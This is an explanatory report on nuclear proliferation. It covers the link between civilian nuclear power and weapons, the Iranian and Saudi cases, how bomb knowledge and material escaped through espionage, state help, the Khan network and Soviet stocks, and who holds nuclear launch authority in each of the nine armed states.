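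A country with reactors also has more to lose from sanctions. Its reactors usually run on imported fuel, and a few foreign companies build most of the world's reactors. The United States imposed sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which a country with a power programme was pursuing weapons, compared with 9 per cent for countries without one. When Taiwanese officials discussed American demands in 1977, they expected nuclear power to provide half of Taiwan's electricity soon, using fuel the United States controlled. Taiwan gave up its weapons programme in the late 1970s, and so did South Korea under similar pressure, although both also feared losing American protection and aid.

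Sweden had planned from the start to make plutonium for weapons as a by-product of nuclear power. By 1963, its nuclear officials had worked out that reactors running on American enriched uranium would be cheaper. Those reactors came with American inspections and produced plutonium less suited to weapons.

These pressures did not stop France, South Africa, India or Pakistan, which all had nuclear power programmes when they acquired nuclear weapons. France did so before the United States had a firm policy against proliferation. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions to continue because of apartheid, whatever they did about weapons. The United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities in the region.

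If Miller is right, policy largely explains why nuclear power and weapons are only weakly linked. In *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), a shorter paper for policymakers, Miller warns that the United States is losing its influence as it sells fewer reactors and less fuel. Russia has taken over much of the market. Russia, China and the other main suppliers belong to the NPT and to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common export rules, but they may enforce those rules less firmly than the United States does.

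### Countries that stop short of a bomb

A count of nuclear-armed states leaves out countries that could build weapons quickly. Researchers call this ability nuclear latency and usually identify it by the presence of an enrichment or reprocessing facility. Miller cites data from Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach showing that 21 countries have built such facilities without acquiring weapons. Fifteen of them had power programmes, so nuclear power is much more closely connected with latency than with weapons.

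Some governments deliberately stop short of building a bomb but keep the option open, which analysts call hedging. This avoids the sanctions, expense and rival programmes that building one could bring. Miller argues that a country with only the latent capability to build a bomb cannot start a nuclear war. It can still alarm its neighbours, who have to guess what it will do in a crisis.

The capacity to build nuclear weapons may also bring influence. Tristan Volpe argues in *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that a government can use the prospect of a bomb to win concessions if it has enough technology to make the threat believable, but not so much that other governments stop believing its promises not to build one.

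### India's reactor for peaceful use

The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada supplied in the 1950s as development aid. The United States sold India the heavy water for the reactor. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked, because the IAEA's safeguards did not yet exist when the parties made the deal. India built its own plant to separate the plutonium. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", which in its view kept the promise.

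Miller and Fuhrmann would both count India as a country where civilian technology came before weapons, but for different reasons. India is one of Miller's five because it was building power reactors. The plutonium for its test came instead from the CIRUS reactor, and only Fuhrmann's data include that kind of help. India also used its plans for nuclear power to justify building the separation plant, which was the most sensitive step.

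Suppliers tightened their rules because of India's nuclear test. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978, the United States stopped nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons unless they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including any they had built themselves. The group adopted the same condition in 1992. India's route to the bomb would therefore be harder to repeat.

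### Iran's missing uranium

Iran has long insisted that its nuclear programme is peaceful, while the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Under a 2015 agreement with major powers, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted extra inspections in return for sanctions relief. In 2017, Miller listed Iran among the countries that would arguably have had nuclear weapons by then without timely intelligence and American sanctions. President Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018, and Iran later stopped the extra inspections and enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far above the level its power reactor uses.

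In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day war and destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants. They attacked again in February 2026, mainly hitting military targets, and killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. After both campaigns, it was still unclear what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, as of 13 June 2025. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to make them.

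Inspectors should normally check uranium stockpiles like Iran's every month. By mid-November 2026 they had not seen Iran's for 17 months, and the IAEA could no longer establish its size, form or location, as EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports.

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

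Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It also said it remained committed to resuming safeguards when conditions allowed. At a meeting of the IAEA's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

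Nuclear power gave Iran a public justification for its enrichment plants, even though the Bushehr power station runs on Russian fuel. Bushehr is the only site in Iran that inspectors have visited since the 2025 war, most recently in September 2026.

Bombing may also make a future programme harder to detect. After Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq obtained enrichment technology largely in secret and was probably within a few years of a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort. Miller notes that American analysts missed the enrichment effort partly because they expected Iraq to use a reactor.

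### The American agreement with Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has no power reactors and no means of making fissile material. It plans to build two large reactors and eventually to produce its own fuel. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia did not want a bomb but would get one "as soon as possible" if Iran got one.

In July 2026, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 30-year agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation that could lead to enrichment on Saudi soil. The two governments will first spend two years studying whether enrichment makes commercial sense. If it does, one option is a plant that Americans build and run, so that Saudi staff have no direct access to the technology. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology under such an agreement, according to *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026). Davenport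 also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia may pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the study finds against it.

The United Arab Emirates accepted much stricter terms than Saudi Arabia when it gave up both enrichment and reprocessing in 2009 (Al-Monitor, 2026). Saudi Arabia does not have to give up either, or adopt the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's wider inspection rules. A separate safeguards agreement allows inspections at short notice, but only at sites involved in its cooperation with the United States. American officials told the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that such provisions more than make up for the missing protocol. The Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal, says inspectors would lack the access needed to look for secret work elsewhere in the country. It also says the agreement would permit enrichment up to 20 per cent,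 the top of the HALEU range.

Miller's research offers some support to each side. Miller argued in 2017 that the United States should stop insisting on terms like those the Emirates accepted, because buyers could turn to Russia and Washington would lose its influence over them. A Saudi nuclear industry that relied on American companies would have a lot to lose from sanctions. But Miller's explanation also depends on other governments detecting a weapons programme in time, and it covers power reactors in general, most of which come without enrichment plants. If Saudi Arabia gets its own enrichment plant, countries with latent capability are the better comparison.

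Congress can block the agreement only by passing a joint resolution within a 90-day review period. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (3 December 2026) predicts that it will enter into force later that month. Trump has said the deal depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, but the text contains no such condition. The Congress that takes office in January could still make the agreement hard to carry out. A Saudi enrichment plant would in any case have to wait for the two-year study.

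## How weapons knowledge and material have escaped their holders

Every nuclear-armed state relied partly on work done in another country to build its first bomb. Even the American project drew on a secret British study, which concluded in 1941 that a bomb would need kilograms of highly enriched uranium rather than tonnes. Since then, weapons knowledge and material have left their custodians (the states and organisations that hold a dangerous capability and control access to it) in four main ways. Spies have passed on secrets, governments have helped their allies, a commercial network has sold stolen designs, and insiders have taken material from poorly guarded stores.

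### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933 and joined its atomic bomb project in 1941. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, where he worked on implosion, the use of conventional explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until it can explode. Codebreakers later identified him from wartime Soviet messages. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, he confessed that he had spied for the Soviet Union since 1942. A British court sent him to prison in March 1950.

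Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed the American design, according to David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that the Soviets copied it because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

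Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project run from six months to about three years. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's history of the project, puts the likely date of a Soviet bomb without espionage at 1951 or 1952. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) reports that the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov told a film-maker that spying had saved one or two years at most. History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, a book review by a former British ambassador to Moscow, cites an estimate of six months to two years. Fuchs thought he had saved the Soviet Union at least a year. Some of these witnesses had reputations to protect. When former intelligence officers claimed the credit in the 1990s, the scientists published records of how much they had worked out for themselves.

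Fuchs could not save the Soviet Union more time because he could not supply uranium. In August 1945, the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough for the project. A Soviet team searching defeated Germany had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, said saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Many estimates credit Fuchs with saving about the same amount of time. By 1951, the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. The stolen design spared the Soviet Union some research, but the country still had to build the mines, reactors and separation plants. By contrast, anyone who steals an AI model needs only enough computing power to run it.

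Soviet leaders were also slow to use the secrets they had. The British study reached Moscow in October 1941, but Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. The Soviet bomb project stayed small until the United States bombed Hiroshima.

### Governments that helped their allies

The Soviet Union agreed in October 1957 to give China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make more. Soviet engineers helped to plan an enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a plutonium complex in the Gobi Desert. By 1959, relations had soured and Moscow was negotiating a nuclear test ban with Washington. Moscow told China that it would not send the sample bomb, and it withdrew its advisers the following year. Chinese engineers finished the Lanzhou plant themselves and used its uranium in China's first test, in October 1964. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969.

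Under secret agreements between France and Israel in 1957, French companies supplied the two facilities Israel needed to make plutonium, a reactor at Dimona and an underground reprocessing plant. President Charles de Gaulle tried to end the arrangement in 1960, but French companies went on to complete much of the work. Historians generally think Israel had its first usable weapons by 1967.

China's help to Pakistan is less well documented. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan wrote that in the early 1980s China supplied a bomb design and about 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two weapons. China has denied helping Pakistan build nuclear weapons, but Chinese-language papers turned up years later among bomb plans that Khan's network had sold to Libya.

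Kroenig argues in *Exporting the Bomb* that governments help other states develop nuclear weapons when doing so will make trouble for a shared enemy. France helped Israel when both saw Egypt as an enemy, and China helped Pakistan after both had fought India. The Soviet Union helped China because it wanted a stronger ally against the United States, but China soon became its rival.

### The Khan network

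In 1972, Khan joined a Dutch engineering firm that did work for URENCO, the enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He helped translate centrifuge documents, and he copied designs and the names of suppliers. At the end of 1975, he left for Pakistan, where he soon took charge of the enrichment programme at Kahuta. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

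Pakistan bought many of its parts from European companies, often through middlemen. In the late 1980s, Khan and some of the same middlemen began selling to other countries. Iran was the first known customer, in 1987. North Korea received centrifuges in the 1990s, and Libya began buying in 1997.

Libya tried to buy an entire weapons programme. It ordered 10,000 centrifuges and received plans for a bomb. In October 2003, authorities acting on American and British intelligence stopped a German-owned ship bound for Libya and found thousands of centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. Muammar Gaddafi's government was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States. It renounced the programme that December, after six years of buying, without having enriched any uranium.

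Iran had more engineers and did better, but it still took 19 years from its first purchase to enrich uranium to reactor-fuel level in a chain of centrifuges. North Korea already had a plutonium programme, and the designs helped it towards a second source of bomb material.

Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and received a pardon the next day. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him, so nobody outside the country knows how much of the trade its army and governments had approved. If they approved a lot of it, some of the trade was state help. Swiss investigators found bomb plans on computers belonging to one family of suppliers, and the Swiss government destroyed those files, but nobody knows how many other copies of the designs remain.

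### The former Soviet stockpile

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left roughly 30,000 warheads and more than 1,000 tonnes of fissile material. The Soviet system had relied on closed cities, armed guards and fear of the police to secure them, and had kept poor records of the material. After the breakup, its guards and scientists went months without pay.

In 1992, an employee of the Luch research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium over five months without the institute noticing. Police caught him by chance while he was with acquaintances they suspected of stealing batteries. Ewell's *NIS Nuclear Smuggling Since 1995* counts at least seven clear thefts between 1992 and 1994 of weapons-usable material that seemed to come from the former Soviet Union.

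In late 1991, the US Congress agreed to pay for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The programme is known as Nunn-Lugar, after the two senators who sponsored it. It paid for fences, alarms and secure railway wagons, funded the destruction of missiles and submarines, and helped weapons scientists find civilian work. In 1994, an American team working with Kazakhstan's government removed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a poorly protected factory and flew it to Tennessee.

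Civilian nuclear power also helped reduce the stock of weapons material. Under a separate agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel between 1993 and 2013. For much of that time, this fuel provided about a tenth of American electricity.

The National Academies, which advise the US government, say the Nunn-Lugar program played an important part in keeping weapons and material away from terrorists. Their *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) also warns that the cooperation behind the program has ended. Russia stopped most joint security work in 2014, and the report describes Russia as now destabilising nuclear norms.

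### Trafficking since 1993

Countries report lost, stolen and smuggled material to the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database. It listed 4,626 incidents by the end of 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Of these, 359 (nearly 8 per cent) probably involved trafficking or malicious use. Nuclear Engineering International reports that another 1,120 were of uncertain intent and 3,147 probably had no connection with trafficking or malicious use.

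Most of the lost or stolen items come from industry, laboratories and hospitals, and thieves often want the scrap metal. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports 730 thefts and attempted thefts. Reported incidents rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older cases.

Very few cases involve material that could go into a bomb. By 2004, the IAEA had confirmed 18 incidents of trafficking in highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gives a later total of 14, 12 involving enriched uranium and two involving plutonium. The total probably fell because the IAEA changed how it classifies old cases. For 2024, Japan's atomic energy agency, the JAEA, reports three incidents linked to trafficking, none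 of which involved either material.

Most seizures of weapons-usable material were also small, at a few grams each, and the last to involve kilograms was in 1994. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Illicit Trafficking* lists nearly 20 known cases totalling almost 20 kilograms, 98 per cent of it highly enriched uranium. That total would be less than one significant quantity (25 kilograms of uranium-235).

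These are records of failed smuggling, and nobody knows how many sales succeeded. Some sellers said they were carrying a sample from a larger stock. Reporting is also voluntary, and a government may prefer not to admit a theft. But if a large black market existed, police would probably have seized more than a few grams at a time over the past thirty years.

### Why the total is still nine

Early forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons were wrong in both directions. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, much sooner than many Americans had expected. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 expert estimate of about 1951. In 1948, the physicist Arthur Compton said he would not be surprised if the Soviet Union had no bomb before 1970.

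By the 1960s, people feared that dozens more countries would build nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s, up from four at the time. Since then, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built nuclear weapons, and South Africa has since given up its own.

Kennedy's figure was close to the number of countries that would have the industry and scientists to make a bomb, but most of them never decided to build one. His warning may also have helped prevent the spread he predicted, since he used it to argue for a ban on nuclear tests, and governments agreed on the NPT five years later.

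Fissile material has been the main technical obstacle to building nuclear weapons. Designs and documents have escaped repeatedly, but material has escaped only in small amounts, except when a government chose to supply it. Producing fissile material takes years and a large organisation, as Libya and Iran found. But if Kemp is right that most states could build basic centrifuges, the difficulty of obtaining material cannot fully explain why so few states have nuclear weapons.

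The years of work also give other governments time to notice. In 1977, Soviet satellites spotted South Africa preparing a test site in the Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, and joint pressure stopped the test, though South Africa went on to build bombs in secret. In 2007, Israel bombed a Syrian reactor that, according to the United States, North Korea had helped build.

The United States has also given its allies a reason not to build nuclear weapons by promising to defend them, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary. About 30 countries rely on this "nuclear umbrella", including Germany, Japan and South Korea, which could all have afforded their own arsenals. The United States combined the promise with threats to withdraw it, as it did with South Korea and Taiwan.

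It is hard to say how much each of these factors mattered, because they depend on one another. Pressure works only if other governments detect the programme in time, and detection is easier because the material takes so long to make. If American promises lost their value, the number of nuclear-armed states could rise without bombs becoming any easier to make.

### States that gave up their weapons

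South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. It had six finished bombs when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation. Some critics also suspected that the white government did not want to leave the bombs to its black successors. Workers took the weapons apart and melted down the uranium, and South Africa joined the NPT in 1991. De Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until 1993. IAEA inspectors then checked the production records and found no sign that anything was missing.

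Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China combined. Kazakhstan had about 1,400 and Belarus fewer than 100. All three agreed in 1992 to join the NPT without nuclear weapons, and the last warheads went to Russia in 1996.

Ukraine bargained hardest, and received compensation for the uranium in the warheads, American money for dismantling missiles and, in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, a pledge by Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders. The memorandum did not commit them to defend Ukraine. Russia broke its pledge when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched its full-scale invasion in 2022.

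Many Ukrainians now regret the decision, and in 1993 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that only nuclear weapons would reliably deter Russia. But the arsenal would have been hard to keep. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine had no plant for making or servicing warheads. Its engineers had built many of the Soviet missiles and might eventually have bypassed the codes, but the country was nearly bankrupt and both Washington and Moscow were pressing it to disarm. Russia's invasion has still made it harder to persuade other countries that they will be safe without nuclear weapons.

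### Could terrorists get a bomb?

If terrorists acquired a nuclear bomb, governments would no longer be the only ones able to carry out a nuclear attack. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, warned in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004) that a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within ten years was more likely than not if governments carried on as they were. Allison thought a capable group could build a crude bomb if it had fissile material, and that Russia and Pakistan might lose some. His remedy was for governments to lock up all fissile material, since terrorists could not make a bomb without it.

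Al-Qaeda sought uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that later released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, looked for it in Australia. In 2007, armed men broke into the South African site that holds uranium from the old weapons programme and shot an employee. They left without uranium, and their aim remains unknown.

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, argues in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that the danger is tiny. He lists about twenty steps a group would have to complete in succession, such as obtaining the material, recruiting people with the right skills, keeping the work secret and delivering the bomb. If each step had an even chance of success, the chance of completing all twenty would be about one in a million. If each had a one-in-three chance, it would be about one in 3.5 billion.

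The result depends heavily on assuming that the steps are independent. A group skilled enough to manage the hardest steps would probably manage many of the others, and one that stole a finished weapon could skip several. There could also be more than one attempt. Mueller's list is more useful for understanding why a plot would be difficult than for estimating how likely one is to succeed.

Allison's forecast did not come true, but that is weaker evidence against it than it might seem. Even if the chance of an attack had been 50% in each decade, there would have been a 25% chance of two decades passing without one. Governments also did some of what Allison asked, and more than thirty countries have got rid of all their highly enriched uranium. Still, the small amounts of material in the trafficking records fit Mueller's view better than Allison's.

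The National Academies committee takes a position between these two. It does not expect a nuclear attack by terrorists soon, because states control almost all the weapons, material and design expertise. Terrorists would need a state to help them, lose control of its weapons or collapse. The committee still thinks more groups may want such a weapon, at a time when American agencies are turning their attention to Russia and China. It considers a dirty bomb more likely, since the ingredients are in ordinary commercial use. The spread of civilian nuclear technology does increase this risk, but a dirty bomb would kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon.

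### New talk of national arsenals

Since 2025, officials in several countries under the American nuclear umbrella have spoken openly about nuclear weapons. Most had begun to doubt that President Trump would defend them. In March 2025, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that the country had to consider the most modern options, including some related to nuclear weapons, and that it was talking to France about protection. That month, President Andrzej Duda asked the United States to station nuclear weapons in Poland. In February 2026, Duda's successor, Karol Nawrocki, said Poland should start working towards a nuclear capability within international rules. The NPT bars Poland from having its own nuclear weapons, so under those rules it would have to rely on an ally's.

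South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, said in February 2025 that nuclear weapons had not been ruled out, but that it was too early to discuss them. In an Asan Institute poll that year, about three-quarters of South Koreans supported having nuclear weapons. Lee Jae-myung, who became president in June 2025, opposes acquiring them, partly because of the sanctions that would follow. But in November 2025 his government obtained American backing for nuclear-powered submarines and for a process that could lead to civilian enrichment and reprocessing.

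An official in the Japanese prime minister's office told reporters in December 2025 that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The government quickly restated its policy of not having them, making them or allowing them into the country. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has held talks with France about European deterrence but has said Germany does not want a bomb of its own. President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal and involve allies more closely in its nuclear planning. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, asked in February 2025 whether his country would get nuclear weapons back if it had to wait years to join NATO.

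None of these governments has announced a weapons programme, and talking about one can be a way to get firmer promises from the United States. Their ability to build a weapon also varies greatly. Poland has no power reactor and no means of making fissile material. South Korea has a large nuclear industry but no enrichment or reprocessing plant. Japan already has several tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil, all under safeguards.

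## Who can order a nuclear launch in each of the nine states

Every nuclear-armed state wants its weapons to fire whenever the proper authority orders it, even after a surprise attack, and never to fire otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma, because steps that serve one aim tend to weaken the other. Locks, codes and requirements for a second person's approval make an unauthorised launch less likely, but they could also block a genuine order if a person needed to carry it out is dead or communications fail.

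*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares how the nine states handle the dilemma. It distinguishes launch authority, the legal power to order the use of nuclear weapons, from the physical ability to fire them. A few people at the top have the authority, while crews much further down have the ability, which most states divide so that nobody can fire a weapon alone.

### From the president to the crew

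In the United States, only the president has the authority to order a nuclear launch. If sensors reported an attack, the president would join an emergency call with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders, according to the Congressional Research Service. They would describe the attack and the possible responses. A military aide who stays close to the president carries the "football", a case that reportedly contains a book of prepared strike plans. The president could choose one of these plans or, if there was time, ask Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, to prepare another.

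The president must then prove their identity. An officer in the Pentagon's command centre issues a challenge, and the president answers with a code from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". The order goes out as a message of about 150 characters containing the chosen plan, its timing and the codes that unlock the missiles and warheads.

At least two of the people who receive the launch message check it against sealed codes from a safe. For land-based missiles, four officers in two separate launch capsules normally have to turn their keys together. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer each enter a combination to open a double safe that holds the firing key. Four people take part in the submarine launch. Nobody can recall a launched missile or order it to destroy itself, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2019) points out.

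A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Detecting the attack and passing on the order would take up much of that time, so some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. This deadline applies only to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before it lands. The president could also wait, since American submarines at sea would survive to retaliate.

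### Who could stop an American order

Neither Congress nor any general can veto the US president's launch order. William Perry, a former defense secretary, said the order can bypass the defense secretary, who couldn't stop it anyway. Officials have sometimes given the impression that the secretary has a veto, and one told the Senate in 2017 that the chain of command runs through the secretary. General Mark Milley told Congress in 2021 that, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command.

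In 1974, when President Richard Nixon was drinking heavily during the Watergate scandal, his defense secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told the Joint Chiefs to bring any emergency order from the president to him or to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger first. Schlesinger had no legal power to intervene, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), and nobody knows what the chiefs would have done if an order had come.

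Officers could still refuse the order. Military law requires them to obey only legal orders, and a nuclear strike has to meet the tests of the law of war, such as proportionality. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to discussion and a revised order more often than to a refusal. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, thinks people who rely on refusal are wrong to picture a president who suddenly goes mad in peacetime. A legal but disastrous order might instead come during a real crisis, from a president who seemed rational and had aggressive advisers.

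Crews have even less information with which to judge an order. Bruce Blair, who was a missile launch officer in the early 1970s, told Princeton Alumni Weekly that there was "really no latitude to question an order". But at least one American submarine captain has said he would insist on confirmation and a reason if a launch order arrived in peacetime.

### The nine states compared

The table follows Lewis and Tertrais and includes later changes in North Korea. Much of it is uncertain because most of these governments publish little about their procedures.

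| State | Who holds authority | Collective deliberation | If the leader is dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Not required | Vice president, then the Speaker of the House and others in a legal order |
| Russia | President, perhaps with the defence minister and chief of the General Staff | Not required | Prime minister; the Perimeter system as a last resort |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Not required | Up to three secretly named deputies, then letters aboard the submarines |
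| France | President | Not required | President of the Senate; secret emergency arrangements |
| China | Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping | Probably, at least in form | No known procedure |
| Israel | Prime minister, with at least one other official, probably the defence minister | Probably no formal process | An acting prime minister |
| India | Prime minister, through a council of senior ministers | Probably | No legal successor, but an alternate chain of command |
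| Pakistan | A committee of ministers and officers, chaired by the prime minister | Probably, with a majority vote if necessary | Foreign minister, then other civilians before any officer |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | No | Retaliation under plans made in advance |

Fewer than forty people across the nine states have a formal part in the decision to launch nuclear weapons, even counting every member of the Chinese, Indian and Pakistani bodies, and on the narrowest reading only the nine leaders decide.

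Lewis and Tertrais group seven of the nine states into two types. In "presidential" systems (the United States, France and Russia), one elected person clearly holds the authority to order a launch. In "parliamentary" systems (Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel), a prime minister who depends on colleagues holds it. Lewis and Tertrais argue that the prime minister would not really decide alone, even where the law gives the decision to one person. China and North Korea fit neither type.

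Britain fits this grouping imperfectly, because its prime minister has no duty to consult anyone. General Charles Guthrie, a former chief of the defence staff, told the BBC in 2008 that if the prime minister "had gone mad", the chief would make sure nobody carried out a launch order. But Blair told the Union of Concerned Scientists that the order goes straight from the prime minister to the submarines through a communications centre, which would leave the chief little chance to intervene.

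Russia may have stronger checks than its place in the "presidential" group suggests. The president, the defence minister and probably the chief of the General Staff each have a communications case called a Cheget. Soviet procedures called for all three to authorise a launch jointly, and the military still holds the launch codes. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told the Union of Concerned Scientists that the system's designers meant to stop one person from ordering a launch, especially a first strike. Alexei Arbatov, a former member of the Russian parliament, thinks there is too little reliable information to tell whether an order needs all three cases.

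### Orders from the dead

An enemy might try to prevent retaliation by killing the leader first. To guard against this, each British prime minister writes four "letters of last resort", one for the commander of each missile submarine, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government. The options put to past prime ministers included retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command. The letters can work because British submarines have no lock that needs a code from outside. The defence ministry says such a lock is unnecessary because of the number of crew who must act together.

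Russia's Perimeter system lets duty officers order a nuclear launch if the Kremlin or the General Staff has already switched it on, nuclear weapons have exploded on Russian territory, and the officers have lost all contact with the political and military leadership. They give the order by launching rockets that broadcast it to the remaining forces. The United States had similar communication rockets until 1991. The name "dead hand", often used for Perimeter, belongs to a fully automatic design from the 1980s that the Soviet Union never put into service.

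Both arrangements could make a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who is confident that the country would retaliate even after the leader's death has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. They also leave a few officers, cut off from everyone else, to judge whether their country still has a government.

### Changes in the past few years

A North Korean law of September 2022 addresses the same fear. Under Article 3, if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately." This clause dates from the 2022 law, although The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* presented it as a revision made in 2026. Outsiders don't know whether "automatically" means launch by a machine or by officers carrying out a plan without waiting for an order.

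Article 89 of the constitution that North Korea introduced in March 2026 gives Kim Jong Un, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, command of the nuclear forces and allows him to delegate the authority to use them. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* shows that the corresponding article of the 2023 constitution made the chairman commander of all the armed forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) interprets the change as a way to ensure a counterstrike in a crisis. Andrei Lankov, a historian of Korea, told The News International that the killing of Iran's leaders had been "the wake-up call".

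Pakistan changed its military command in November 2025 through a constitutional amendment and related laws. These changes made the army chief, Asim Munir, chief of all the defence forces as well, and abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs. A new Commander of the National Strategic Command, always an army general, has taken over nuclear responsibilities. The prime minister appoints this commander on the army chief's recommendation, and nobody can challenge an extension of the term in court, according to The Express Tribune.

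The Wire's *How the 27th Amendment Shifts Pakistan Army's Military Control Over Nuclear Weapons*, published in India, concludes that Munir, the army chief, now has total authority over the arsenal. An Asia Times article disagreed, saying that the prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use, and that control will stay the same. Asia Times seems right about the law. But the army chief now has more influence over who runs the nuclear forces, and the Union of Concerned Scientists thought in 2017 that the army would probably make the real decision.

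China's procedures may have become less collective. In 2019, its Central Military Commission had seven members, and Xi was the only civilian. Purges had already removed other generals from the commission when the defence ministry announced investigations of Generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in January 2026. This left Xi with one active colleague on the commission, General Zhang Shengmin.

France is planning more closely with its allies, but they have no say in the decision to launch, which President Macron said in March 2025 would remain with the French president.

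American procedure has not changed either, despite the war with Iran. In May 2026, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the political scientist Rose McDermott warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the war made it more dangerous to leave the launch decision to President Trump, whose psychology they thought could lead to unwise nuclear use. By the start of September, Trump had ruled out using nuclear weapons against Iran (Nicastro, 2026, *Iran War Day 186*), but he could lawfully have changed his mind.

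### Locks and two-person rules

All the nuclear-armed states except North Korea say they require two people to act together at some points in the chain of command. In some cases each person has half of a code. France has a security chain separate from the one that carries out the order, with its own military police unit to check that the order is genuine. Pakistan requires three people at certain steps.

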